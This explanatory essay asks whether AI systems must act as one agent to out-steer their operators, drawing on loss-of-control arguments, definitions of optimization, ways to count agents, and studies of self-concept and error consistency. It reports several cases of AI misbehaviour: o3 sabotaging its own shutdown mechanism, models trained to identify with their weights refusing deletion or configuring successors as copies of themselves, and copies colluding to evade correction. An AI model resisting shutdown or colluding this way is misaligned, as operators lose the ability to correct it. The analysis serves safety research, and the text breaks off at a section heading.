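# Whether AI systems must form a single agent to steer outcomes against their operators

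## What it means to out-steer an operator, and why a single agent is usually assumed

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the AI systems they run, or that the systems' behaviour keeps people from achieving their aims. Researchers, AI companies and governments all discuss it as a serious risk. In the best-known version, a single, very capable system with a goal of its own plans against the people in charge of it and defeats them.

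Companies often build AI systems that don't look like a single agent. A company may run many instances, or running copies, of a language model at once, each with its own task and its own context, the text it works from. Software called a scaffold gives the model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. Some instances pass parts of a job to others, called subagents. The instances may share no goal beyond the current task, and many never exchange a message.

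Could a collection like that also steer events to an outcome its operators do not want, and sustain that outcome? An operator is the person or organisation that deploys an AI system and has the right to direct, correct or stop it. The developer that trained a model and the business that deploys it can want different things, and then it matters which one we mean. If only a unified agent can out-steer its operators, they can concentrate on looking for hidden goals in single systems and keeping those systems apart. Those measures could succeed and still not prevent out-steering if a loose collection can do it too.

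### The argument with one agent in it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the current statement of the familiar argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the argument's conclusion as "the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that we lose control of it". The argument has four steps.

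1. A system capable enough to do long and difficult tasks behaves as though it has goals.
2. Its goals differ from those of its operators.
3. It foresees how the operators will respond, and plans around them.
4. It does this better than they do, so they lose.

In the first step, "wants" describes what an AI does and doesn't imply feelings. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that an AI wants something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable systems to do this. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they argue that companies will keep pushing for AI that can solve bigger problems, and that persistence helps with those even when the target is slightly wrong.

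Their second step is to separate prediction from steering. Excellent predictors tend to agree because their predictions are checked against the same reality, but excellent generals on opposite sides of a war steer toward different outcomes. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* concludes that more training makes an AI's predictions more accurate without bringing the outcome it steers toward any closer to the one people would choose. Once that outcome is wrong, the third step follows fairly naturally: an operator who tries to correct the system is an obstacle, and staying in operation helps with nearly any goal (the literature calls this instrumental convergence).

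Nick Bostrom gave an earlier version of this picture in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the first system to get far enough ahead might form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, and that a system too weak to win might cooperate until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. This was consistent with how researchers modelled AI systems when Yudkowsky and Bostrom were prominent, which was as rational agents acting to maximise expected value, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risk from AI.

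The argument assumes a single agent at several points. Its first two steps refer to "the system" and "its goals", which treats the system as one thing with one set of goals. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, they say it shows that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, a single scale on which it trades outcomes off against each other. But the theorem is about a single chooser, so applying it to a thousand instances already assumes that they choose as one. The third step also requires that whatever part of the system learns what the operators intend can inform the part that acts. The fourth step compares the operators with the whole of the system's ability, which only makes sense if all of that ability serves the same goals.

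In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call a single dominant AI plausible, since a breakthrough could give one system a decisive head start, but they do not claim that this must happen. They suggest that several AIs might instead build a joint successor to represent their combined goals, or merge their minds to avoid losses from competition. They doubt schemes in which AIs police one another. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares such a scheme to a city of sociopaths with a few children nominally in charge. The children are safe only while the factions fight, until the sociopaths realize they could take the treasure chest and split it. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), partly a reply to a list by Yudkowsky, records his earlier, similar concern that many co-equal AIs with different goals would cooperate well enough to function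 as one.

The argument allows for many AIs, but it assumes they join forces before they win. It leaves out the case in which the operators lose even though the AIs never strike a bargain or merge.

### Steering without an agent

Examining that case requires a definition of steering that does not assume an agent. Steering here means bringing about a particular set of outcomes from many starting points and despite disturbances. Two attempts to make this definition precise are useful but have different flaws.

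Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) puts a number on it. List every outcome that could have occurred. Rank them from best to worst by the preferences of whatever did the steering. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that happened, and then compute

bits = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the actual one).

An outcome in the top half scores 1 bit, and each further bit halves that fraction, so an outcome in the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If some outcomes would be more likely than others without any steering, the observer weights each one by that probability. The observer must therefore also provide these baseline probabilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several such measures, includes them in its general set-up as a "default distribution".

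The formula doesn't depend on what produced the outcome, so a chess program, a company or a forest can have a score. The problem is deciding which ranking of outcomes to use. Thirty coin flips produce one string out of 2³⁰, a little over a billion. That result counts as 30 bits of optimization if some mind wanted exactly that string and as noise if nobody did, and the flips alone can't show which. *Defining optimization* makes the general point that one can take any course of events and declare that its end point was the target all along.

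Yudkowsky's answer to this problem is to infer what a process prefers from part of the evidence, then check whether the inferred ranking helps predict the rest. This works well for Stockfish, a chess program whose preferences are known and which reaches checkmate whatever its human opponent tries. It works less well for a group of AI instances, because nobody wrote down what the group jointly prefers, and an investigator who arrives after a bad result can always claim that the group preferred that result. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post added that if any real optimiser in some domain would have scored at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

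A bad score on the operators' own ranking, the only one available, does not show that something steered against them. If the operators want the best 1 in 1,024 outcomes, blind chance will give them something else 1,023 times out of 1,024. Bad outcomes would need an explanation beyond chance if they kept landing in the same small region.

In 2020, Alex Flint proposed a definition based on this kind of regularity rather than the ranking. It has three parts: a target set of configurations, a larger basin of configurations from which the system tends to move towards the target, and a tendency to keep moving there when something disturbs the system on the way. The simplest case is a ball in a bowl, where the target is the bottom and the basin is the whole inner surface. If someone pushes the ball when it is halfway down, it still ends at the bottom. Billiard balls on a table do not qualify, because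 if someone nudges one ball in mid-roll, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite does not qualify either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

Flint treats this as a matter of degree. A barrier stops the ball if only gravity is moving it, but a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom would lift it over. Adding the robot makes the system more robust to changes in its environment, but it also adds a weak point, since cutting one wire can now stop the system. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a similar progression in its online chapter *The Road to Wanting*, from thermostats through wasps to animals that act as though they want things. The range of obstacles they can deal with grows along the way.

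The important example here is a tree. It grows towards full size from a seed or sapling, keeps growing if it loses a branch, and may sprout again even from a stump. Yet it has no identifiable engine separate from the thing it works on. That makes a tree hard to stop in a way the robot is not, although, like the robot, it cannot change its tactics.

Critics found Flint's definition too broad. A metal bar cooling to an even temperature seems to satisfy it, as do epidemics and runaway global warming. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring". One critic wanted to add learning, the ability to steer in a world whose workings the system did not know beforehand, and asked for an example of an AI system that optimises in Flint's sense without being an agent. Flint had offered only trees. The challenge is fair, and much of the dispute about unity depends on whether anyone can meet it. Flint's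 definition also depends on the observer's choices, since somebody still has to say which configurations count as the target. But once the target is chosen, the claim that a system is optimising can be tested by disturbing the system and watching where it goes.

The single-agent argument rests on a very similar idea. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Soares says that an AI wants an outcome if it causes that outcome from many starting setups and despite many obstacles. This definition does not limit wanting to a single agent. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a critical review of the book, observes that markets both predict and steer, and so meet Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence.

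### What operators need to stay in control

When an AI system out-steers its operators, they lose control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to choose goals that are achievable but would not come about on their own, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens regardless, or a fair lottery, because nobody can reliably bring about a chosen result. The paper lists four requirements for control, which an office heating system can illustrate.

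- **Setting goals.** The office manager must be able to decide on 20°C, and to change her mind later.
- **A control loop.** Something must sense the temperature, decide what to do and intervene, over and over.
- **Requisite variety.** The system needs enough different responses to match what the environment throws at it, a principle from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year.
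- **Aligned subgoals.** Where a system has parts with goals of their own, those goals must serve the larger one. A delivery company depends on drivers who intend to arrive.

The requirement of variety concerns the range of responses a system will actually use, so a powerful heater locked at half power counts as a weak one. Enforcing alignment on a system's parts often narrows that range. Subagents may be unable to cope with surprises if the operator scripts their every move, but giving them latitude creates more places where their goals can diverge from the operator's.

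Control also depends on which goal and which level we consider. A shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling each sheep, and someone who runs a thousand AI instances is in roughly the same position. Conversely, every part can do what it should while the whole fails to achieve the larger goal.

Chin and colleagues stress that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In their example, research journals receive more AI-generated submissions than their editors can handle, so the editors can no longer do their job. This kind of loss is broader than out-steering, because the submissions need not push the journal toward any particular outcome. Out-steering requires that the operators lose control of an outcome and that something keeps that outcome in place.

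### A test in three parts

Together, these points give three questions to ask of any collective. A collective here is any set of instances whose combined effect we are considering, whether or not they communicate.

1. Is the outcome against the operators' will?
2. Does the collective reach it from many starting points?
3. Does it survive correction?

An outcome counts as out-steering only if the operators don't want it, it recurs from many starting points, and it persists when they try to correct it. An unwanted outcome that depends on one particular starting point is an accident, and one that recurs from many starting points but goes away when the operators correct it is drift.

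Suppose the office thermostat's sensor reads 3 degrees too low. With the dial at 20, the heating runs until the sensor shows 20 and the room is really at 23. The room reaches 23 whether it starts at 5 degrees or 15, in mild weather or in frost, and returns there after someone opens a window. The manager does not want 23, but when she turns the dial down to 17, the room settles at 20. The sensor still reads 3 degrees too low, but the fault does not counteract her change, which makes this a case of drift.

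Now suppose that faulty software adjusts the error to keep the room at 23 degrees. When the manager turns the dial to 17, the error grows to 6 degrees, and when she tries 14, it grows to 9. As far as the dial is concerned, the device now out-steers her without a plan or any model of her, though she can still unplug it.

Whether an outcome survives correction depends on which correction the operators try. They can stop an instance, rewrite its instructions, remove a permission, retrain the model or switch everything off. Very little survives a complete shutdown, but an operator whose business depends on the system may be unwilling to shut it down. A claim that an outcome survives correction should therefore say which corrections the operators tried and which stronger ones they held back. If nobody has tried to correct the outcome, it is not yet known whether it would survive.

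A permanent outcome is not necessarily a case of out-steering. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database through a freak sequence of errors, no correction will bring the data back, but the loss is still an accident because other starting points would not have led to it. An accident can also do more damage than out-steering, because the test does not measure harm.

Classifying a real incident usually takes more information than a headline provides. Chin and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy. That would be an accident if it happened in one odd conversation, but drift if it happened across many differently worded requests and stopped once the airline changed the chatbot's instructions. They also cite AI systems in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. The classification there would also depend on how the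 errors changed when officials tried to fix them.

### One operator or many

So far there has been one office manager. Let two tenants share an open-plan floor. One has a heater set to 22 degrees and the other has an air conditioner set to 19, and each machine works harder the further the room is from its setting. If they are equally strong, and one ignores the weather outside, the room settles where their efforts cancel:

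22 − T = T − 19, so T = 20.5.

Neither tenant chose 20.5 degrees, and both machines run all day to maintain it. Yet each tenant still controls their own machine, which responds when they turn the dial. If the first tenant turns the heater up to 23, the room warms only to 21, because the other machine's response cancels half of the correction.

The tenants' case differs from that of a company that runs a thousand instances and loses control of their joint effect. The company has authority over all the instances and has failed to control them, whereas the tenants have no shared authority. The third question has two answers for the tenants, because neither can change the temperature from 20.5 degrees alone, but they could quickly change it together if they agreed. With many operators, one has to say whether an outcome resists each of them separately or all of them together. The framework of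 Chin and colleagues is less developed here, and they name game-theoretic situations with several agents as a possible extension.

### Three senses of "unified"

People who argue over whether dangerous AI must be unified often mean different things by "unified". A system can be one *entity*, with a boundary that lets us count it as a single actor. It can have one *goal*, so that all its parts push towards the same outcome. Or it can follow one *plan*, so that what one part learns changes what another part does to carry out a shared course of action. Even in ordinary cases, a system can be unified in one of these senses but not another.

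| Case | One entity? | One goal? | One plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish in a game of chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A delivery company and its drivers | Depends where one draws the boundary | Only in part | Yes |
| Mathematicians on several continents | Only loosely | Broadly | No |
| The two tenants' machines | No | No | No |

In the familiar argument, a unified agent has one goal and shares the information needed to plan for it among its parts. It could be a thousand instances on different computers, as long as they pursued the same goal and kept each other informed. A single instance whose goal changed from one hour to the next would not be unified.

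Yudkowsky and Soares's replies about multiple AIs rely on different senses of "single agent". AIs that fuse, or build a joint successor, end up as one entity with one goal. AIs that collude to seize resources and divide them keep their separate goals and share only a plan, so collusion depends mostly on that plan. Of the three senses (one entity, one goal and one plan), being one entity seems to matter least. It is also the hardest to define, because the number of agents in a deployment depends on whether one counts instances, scaffolds, models or groups.

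## What counts as one AI agent: the instance, the scaffold, the model or the group

Suppose a company uses AI to handle its suppliers' invoices. An orchestrator, the instance that plans and assigns the work, divides the year's invoices among 20 subagents. Seventeen are checkers, which compare each invoice with the matching order, and three are reviewers, which decide whether the company should pay. The orchestrator and the reviewers run on a large model from one developer, and the checkers run on a smaller, cheaper model from another. How many AI agents work for the company?

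There are at least six places to draw the boundary of an agent. The most obvious is around each instance, which gives 21 agents. The smallest candidate is a forward pass, the single computation in which a model processes the text so far and produces the next token (a word or a piece of one). Another is the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds.

| What counts as the agent | Number in the invoice deployment |
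|---|---|
| A forward pass | About 210,000, if each instance writes 10,000 tokens |
| A conversation or run | 21 |
| A scaffold with its subagents | 1 |
| A persona | 2 if it is the character each developer trained into its model; 3 if it is the role in the company's instructions (manager, checker, reviewer) |
| The weights | 2 |
| All copies of a model together | 2, both mostly outside the company |

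Different ways of counting agents are useful for different purposes. An engineer tracing a wrong payment needs to examine the run, while a developer who wants to remove a fault introduced by training needs to examine the weights. Choosing a larger unit doesn't settle the question either, because the scaffold and the models overlap without one containing the other. The scaffold contains instances of two models, and each model also has instances working for thousands of other customers.

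### Aspens, apple trees and fungi

Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) traces confusion about what counts as one AI agent to human experience. A person's body, mind and motives stay together, so we can say that someone climbed Everest without specifying which of the three we mean. The equivalents in AI systems can be separated, and Kulveit suggests that plants and fungi are a better guide than people.

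Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trees growing from one root system. Each tree looks like an individual because the others stay up if someone cuts it down, but by some estimates the whole grove, at 6,600 tons, is the largest single organism on Earth. Most commercial apple trees are single trees with two sets of genes, because growers graft the fruiting branches of one variety onto the roots of another. Mushrooms are the visible organs of underground networks that can cover thousands of acres.

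The 17 checkers are a little like Pando's trees, and the scaffold with its two models is closer to a grafted apple. But roots physically join Pando's trees, while two copies of a model on separate servers have no connection unless somebody builds one. The copies are more like Pando cuttings planted in different countries, and Kulveit leaves open whether such a cutting would still be Pando.

Personas and weights don't correspond one to one. Kulveit points out that the same weights could support a polite assistant called Claude and a sneaky one called Fraud, and that a developer could probably recreate a character in a different model by training it on enough examples. He also considers grouping together all current AIs, whose similar training might make them a loosely coordinated "superorganism".

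Kulveit thinks human assumptions mislead researchers in two opposite ways. Researchers expect an AI to have the stable motives of a person, so they read too much into what it does in an artificial dilemma. They also expect separate AIs to be as separate as people, so they miss cooperation that needs no messages. He illustrates the second mistake with a person who holds a toothpick in each hand and makes the hands fence. The person can easily stage a fight, but a real one is hard because the same brain controls both hands. Safety schemes that set AIs against each other rely on predictions from game theory, which depend on who the players are.

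In the invoice deployment, the reviewers and the checkers run on different models, so they are not much like two hands of one person. But the reviewers and the orchestrator run on the same model, so if the company asks the reviewers to criticise the orchestrator's plan, it is asking a model to oppose itself. Even here the analogy overstates the similarity a bit, because a person's hands share information from moment to moment, while separate instances may share only their training. Kulveit offers intuitions about what could happen, so evidence that it does happen has to come from elsewhere.

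### Thin and thick identity

Courts need to know which AI acted before they can do much about it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a person who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. By then the small agents no longer exist, and no one will say who runs the instance that approved the route.

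The three authors distinguish two kinds of identity the law might want. *Thin identity* ties each action by an AI to a human or company that can answer for it. *Thick identity* sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that penalties and incentives reach whatever made the decision. They think thin identity will not be enough, because those people and companies often cannot foresee or watch what their AIs do.

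They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna doesn't deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on. Only punishing both will then work, so the law has to treat them as one agent. The twins have separate bodies in both cases, so the number of agents depends on their goals.

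In the invoice example, all 21 instances act for one company, so they share one thin identity. The thick count depends on their goals, which a diagram of the software doesn't show. It could be 1 if everything in the deployment serves the same goal, 2 if training has given the checkers' model a preference for clearing invoices quickly that the other model lacks, or 0 if the instances have no stable goals.

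Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell what counts as one AI agent. Instances appear and vanish, developers replace parts of a system one by one, and a copy may carry over only some of the original's memory. Two instances can also behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold money and computing power, and every official act would need its digital certificate. Since those resources help with almost any goal, the AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that share their goals. Badly organised A-corps would go broke.

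A-corps would create countable units instead of discovering existing ones, which may be all a court needs. But the incentives that make an A-corp easy to sue also reward a loose set of AIs for becoming a unified agent with its own budget, which is awkward for anyone worried about control.

### When a group is one agent

Philosophers faced a similar question about companies and committees long before AI. The best-known theory of group agency comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. This definition doesn't require a single body or brain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) applies the theory to AI and suggests that advanced AI agents could form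 group agents, such as fully automated corporations, either by design or because market forces bring services together.

A group's view can differ from the views of its members. Suppose company policy is to pay an invoice if it is genuine and due, and the three reviewers judge one as follows.

| | Genuine? | Due? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | No |
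| Reviewer C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the scaffold takes a majority vote on each of the first two questions and then applies the policy, it pays the invoice, even though two of the three reviewers would refuse. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The group concludes that the invoice is payable, but inspecting the reviewers one at a time would suggest a refusal.

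To show that a set of instances is a group agent in this sense, a researcher would have to find the group's representations and motives and show that its behaviour follows them. A shared ledger might hold the representations, and a standing list of priorities the motives. The researcher could replace half the instances and see whether the work continues as before, or change a ledger entry and see whether all the instances act on the new one. Similar outputs are not enough, because the group has no view of its own if each instance works only from its own context and nothing reconciles their views.

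The causal definition depends on how a system's behaviour changes, so applying it doesn't require finding beliefs inside the system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy, or way of choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

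Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chance of getting the cheese is

choosing right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

choosing left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

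If the experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two numbers swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts choosing left passes the test. The experimenter could also keep the cheese mostly on the right and make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way. The mouse should then aim left to end up on the right.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend this approach to groups. They treat a group as one agent when its behavior can be predicted by assuming that its joint actions are rational and goal-directed. One of their examples is a common machine learning design with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic is trained to predict rewards accurately, and the actor is trained to get high predictions from the critic. Neither part aims at the true reward, but the pair acts as though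 it does.

A researcher could try this on the invoices. Suppose the deployment seems to aim at having as few open invoices as possible, and that paying an invoice closes it. The researcher changes the accounting system so that sending the supplier a query also closes the invoice, and closes it faster than paying does. The researcher tells only the orchestrator about the change. If the whole deployment shifts from payments to queries, treating it as one agent predicts its behaviour well. If only the orchestrator's own work changes, treating the deployment as one agent predicts its behaviour badly. If nothing changes, the deployment may not have that goal, or the instances that needed to know about the change may not have found out.

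The causal test also has problems. Jørgensen and colleagues note that anything counts as an agent if its goal can be one that every outcome satisfies equally, so they add a condition to exclude trivial cases. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that, under Kenton and colleagues' method, whether essentially the same situation contains an agent can depend on how the researcher draws the causal model. It also objects that the method assumes some variables represent the agent's goals, and that it gives a yes-or-no answer although agency seems to come in degrees.

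Language models make it even harder to decide how to model the system. Kenton and colleagues say that a learned policy is generally not an agent once training ends, because it can no longer adapt, but that the policy and its training process together are an agent. A language model instance with frozen weights can still read about a change and make a new plan. Whether this counts as adaptation or as a fixed rule responding to new input depends on what we call its policy.

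### What a model takes itself to be

All these criteria are ways for an outside observer to count agents. A model may also have learned its own view of what "I" refers to, which could affect its behavior even if the view is wrong. Some of the agents involved in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face identified exact duplicates of themselves, so this has already come up in practice.

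Arbel and colleagues cite an early hint from Palisade Research, which found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when warned that the computer held their only copy. This fits the idea that some models care about their copies, but changing the wording can affect a model for many reasons.

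In *The Artificial Self* (2026), Raymond Douglas, Kulveit and their colleagues used system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to give models different boundaries for the self. They measured the effect on a test of misaligned behaviour and on which identities the models said they preferred. They argue that moving the boundary can change behaviour as much as changing the goals does. Hao and Ho (2026) summarise the experiments in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*.

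Hao and Ho trained models to draw the boundary of "I" in different places. They took five models whose weights anyone can download and trained separate versions of each on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" means. Depending on the version, "I" meant the weights, the running instance, the family of related models, the goal or the stable preferences. The dialogues covered when the self continues and when it ends, and a separate model checked that they contained no preferences, intentions or value judgments. Hao and Ho then gave the models scenarios with a fixed set of answers.

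Each version became more protective of whatever it was trained to identify with. Versions trained to identify with their weights refused a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. The increase was 52 points for ending the instance, 27 for the family, 24 for the preferences and 8 for the goal. The versions mostly became more willing to accept changes to other things, so the training did not make them more resistant to change in general.

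The answers about copies bear more directly on how to count. The figures are averages over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Calls an identical copy itself | Accepts shutdown if an identical copy takes over | Accepts shutdown if an unrelated model takes over | Approves a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| The weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
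| The model family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| The goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| The preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
| The instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

Whether a model accepts a shutdown can depend on what it has learned to treat as itself. A model that identifies with its weights will usually let an operator end one deployment if the same weights continue elsewhere. That makes each copy easier to stop but may make the whole set of copies harder to remove.

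The replication figures are less reliable than the averages suggest. One of the five models, Gemma, approved a copy of itself 69% of the time before the added training and only 3% to 12% afterwards, whereas approval rose in the other four. Another, gpt-oss, mostly refused to answer before training, and the researchers counted refusals as non-approval, which lowers the baseline.

Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. In 96% of cases, the original models configured it to follow the operator. Models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41% to 46% of cases, and most often made it a continuation of themselves instead. The paper describes this as going against the operator's instruction, but the scenario states only that the operator asked for a successor and that the model is deciding how to configure it. In the shutdown and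 deletion scenarios, the operator also leaves the decision to the model, so a model that declines is not defying an order. The study used one training run per version and no real tools, so it shows that a self-description can change what models say they would choose, but does not test whether they would resist correction.

### What the count settles

The count affects whose goals an operator should examine. If the scaffold is the agent, inspecting each instance separately can miss the goal, just as inspecting each reviewer misses the group's decision to pay. It also affects whether safeguards that depend on separate parties will work, because copies that treat one another as the same party have less reason to report each other. (Copies can share a bias without any such loyalty, which is a different problem.)

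Which of these counts as the agent also affects where to apply a correction. Restarting a checker fixes a mistake in its context, but not a fault in the weights, which the replacement will share, or a bad voting rule in the scaffold, which retraining won't fix either.

The number of agents in a system does not determine whether its operators lose control. The faulty office thermostat counteracts every turn of the dial, so its operator cannot steer the temperature through the usual controls. Yet it is not an agent under the causal definition, because it would behave the same way if the heater began to cool the room. Stockfish is clearly one agent with one goal, and anyone can stop it by closing the program.

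The count may well matter more than this, because the third part of the test is whether an outcome survives correction, and a correction needs a target. Suppose the company finds one checker approving fraudulent invoices and removes it. If the checkers are 17 separate agents, this solves the problem. If they behave like the twins who are happy as long as either succeeds, losing one checker barely affects their chance of success, and one might even draw attention to itself so that the others can continue. An operator who counted them as separate agents would wrongly conclude that the correction had worked. Arbel and colleagues similarly argue that law and alignment training can both target the wrong thing when agents are not counted according to their goals.

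The best reply is that the operator can discover this mistake without knowing how many agents there are. If fraudulent payments resume after the company removes the checker, the correction was too narrow, and the company can try a wider one by replacing the checkers' model, rewriting the scaffold or stopping the deployment. The company can tell from the payments whether it is in control, even if it can't tell whether there were 17 agents, one or none.

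That reply is convincing when the operator can safely make several attempts, but much less so when a failed correction does irreversible damage or when the system behaves well only until the inspection ends. The operator then has to predict which correction will hold before trying it, and a mistake about which instances share a goal could have serious consequences.

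## How copies can push the same way without communicating

If the model behind the company's 17 checkers learned in training to approve invoices slightly too readily, each checker tends to make the same error, even with no information about the others. This is correlation, in which instances act alike without communicating because they share weights, training or circumstances.

When copies of a model err in the same direction, their errors add up, whereas errors in random directions mostly cancel out.

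### Consistent and inconsistent errors

The machine learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that the errors of very capable AI would be mostly inconsistent. His "hot mess theory" holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. To test it, he recruited 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Some listed 60 organisms, people, institutions and AI models. Others ranked the list by intelligence, and a separate group ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains each entity's behaviour. Within each category, the entities one group judged smarter were those the other group judged less coherent.

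The coherence rankings varied widely from person to person, and Sohl-Dickstein treats the survey as a pilot. He also concedes that an entity could become more effective even as it becomes less coherent, because its effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If an entity has 10 units of ability and applies half of them coherently, its effective ability is 5. If its ability then grows to 100 units and it applies only a fifth of them coherently, its effective ability rises to 20.

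Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the fair price of a delivery is £100, and a checker estimates it four times as £103, £97, £101 and £107. The average is £102, so the bias is 2 and bias² is 4. The answers differ from their average by 1, −5, −1 and 5, so the variance is (1 + 25 + 1 + 25) ÷ 4 = 13. The mean squared error is bias² plus variance, which is 17.

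*Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, here 13 ÷ 17, or about 76%. A score of 0 means every run makes the same mistake, and a score of 1 means the mistakes have no consistent direction. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version of the formula that compares probability distributions over the answers, and report similar results with other versions.

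Statisticians usually apply this formula to a model that they retrain many times. Hägele and colleagues instead run one trained model repeatedly on the same task, at least 30 times in most of their experiments. Each run is a copy that can't communicate with the others, so the study also measures the extent to which copies make the same errors.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They answered graduate-level science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about their attitudes to matters such as being shut down. They also fixed real software bugs in SWE-bench, measured by which automated tests their code passed. All these models date from 2025, and there seems to be no published replication on newer ones.

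The most robust result was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether hard questions were causing both the long reasoning and the scattered answers, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one.

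As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

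Averaging several answers to the same question, known as ensembling, made errors more consistent. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues present ensembling as a way to reduce erratic behaviour, but an impractical one when a model takes actions in the world that it cannot undo.

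### Accidents or a wrong goal?

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for badly chosen goals that developers train for. Those would show up as bias, and they want more research on them.

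Critics objected that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure the size of the bias. A model can have a high error-incoherence and still have enough bias to be dangerous. A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer scores 0, the lowest possible incoherence. The measure also counts deliberate variety as variance, even when the variety is useful, as when a good poker player bluffs unpredictably.

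Another objection is that the questions, rather than the models, may explain why longer reasoning goes with more scattered answers. Splitting the runs on each question controls for its difficulty, but a long argument may be able to reach more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, longer reasoning would go with more scattered answers whatever model produced it. Critics also said that the paper overstated its results on model size, since in most of those experiments larger models were about as consistent as smaller ones or more so.

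One author agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency across runs and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence, and the team revised its blog post. Another defended the basic inference that a model whose errors are mostly variance is safer, arguing that any wrong goal it pursues is unlikely to be the same across instances or over time.

That defence is reasonable for a single instance but much weaker for many. Sohl-Dickstein reportedly said, in a Twitter discussion of his 2023 essay, that losing control of a collection of hot messes was a worryingly plausible risk. The essay doesn't include the remark or explain how such a loss of control could happen, but the finding about ensembling suggests one way. Averaging removes variance and leaves bias, whether an engineer averages the answers or the effects of many instances add up in the world.

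### A small bias in a million instances

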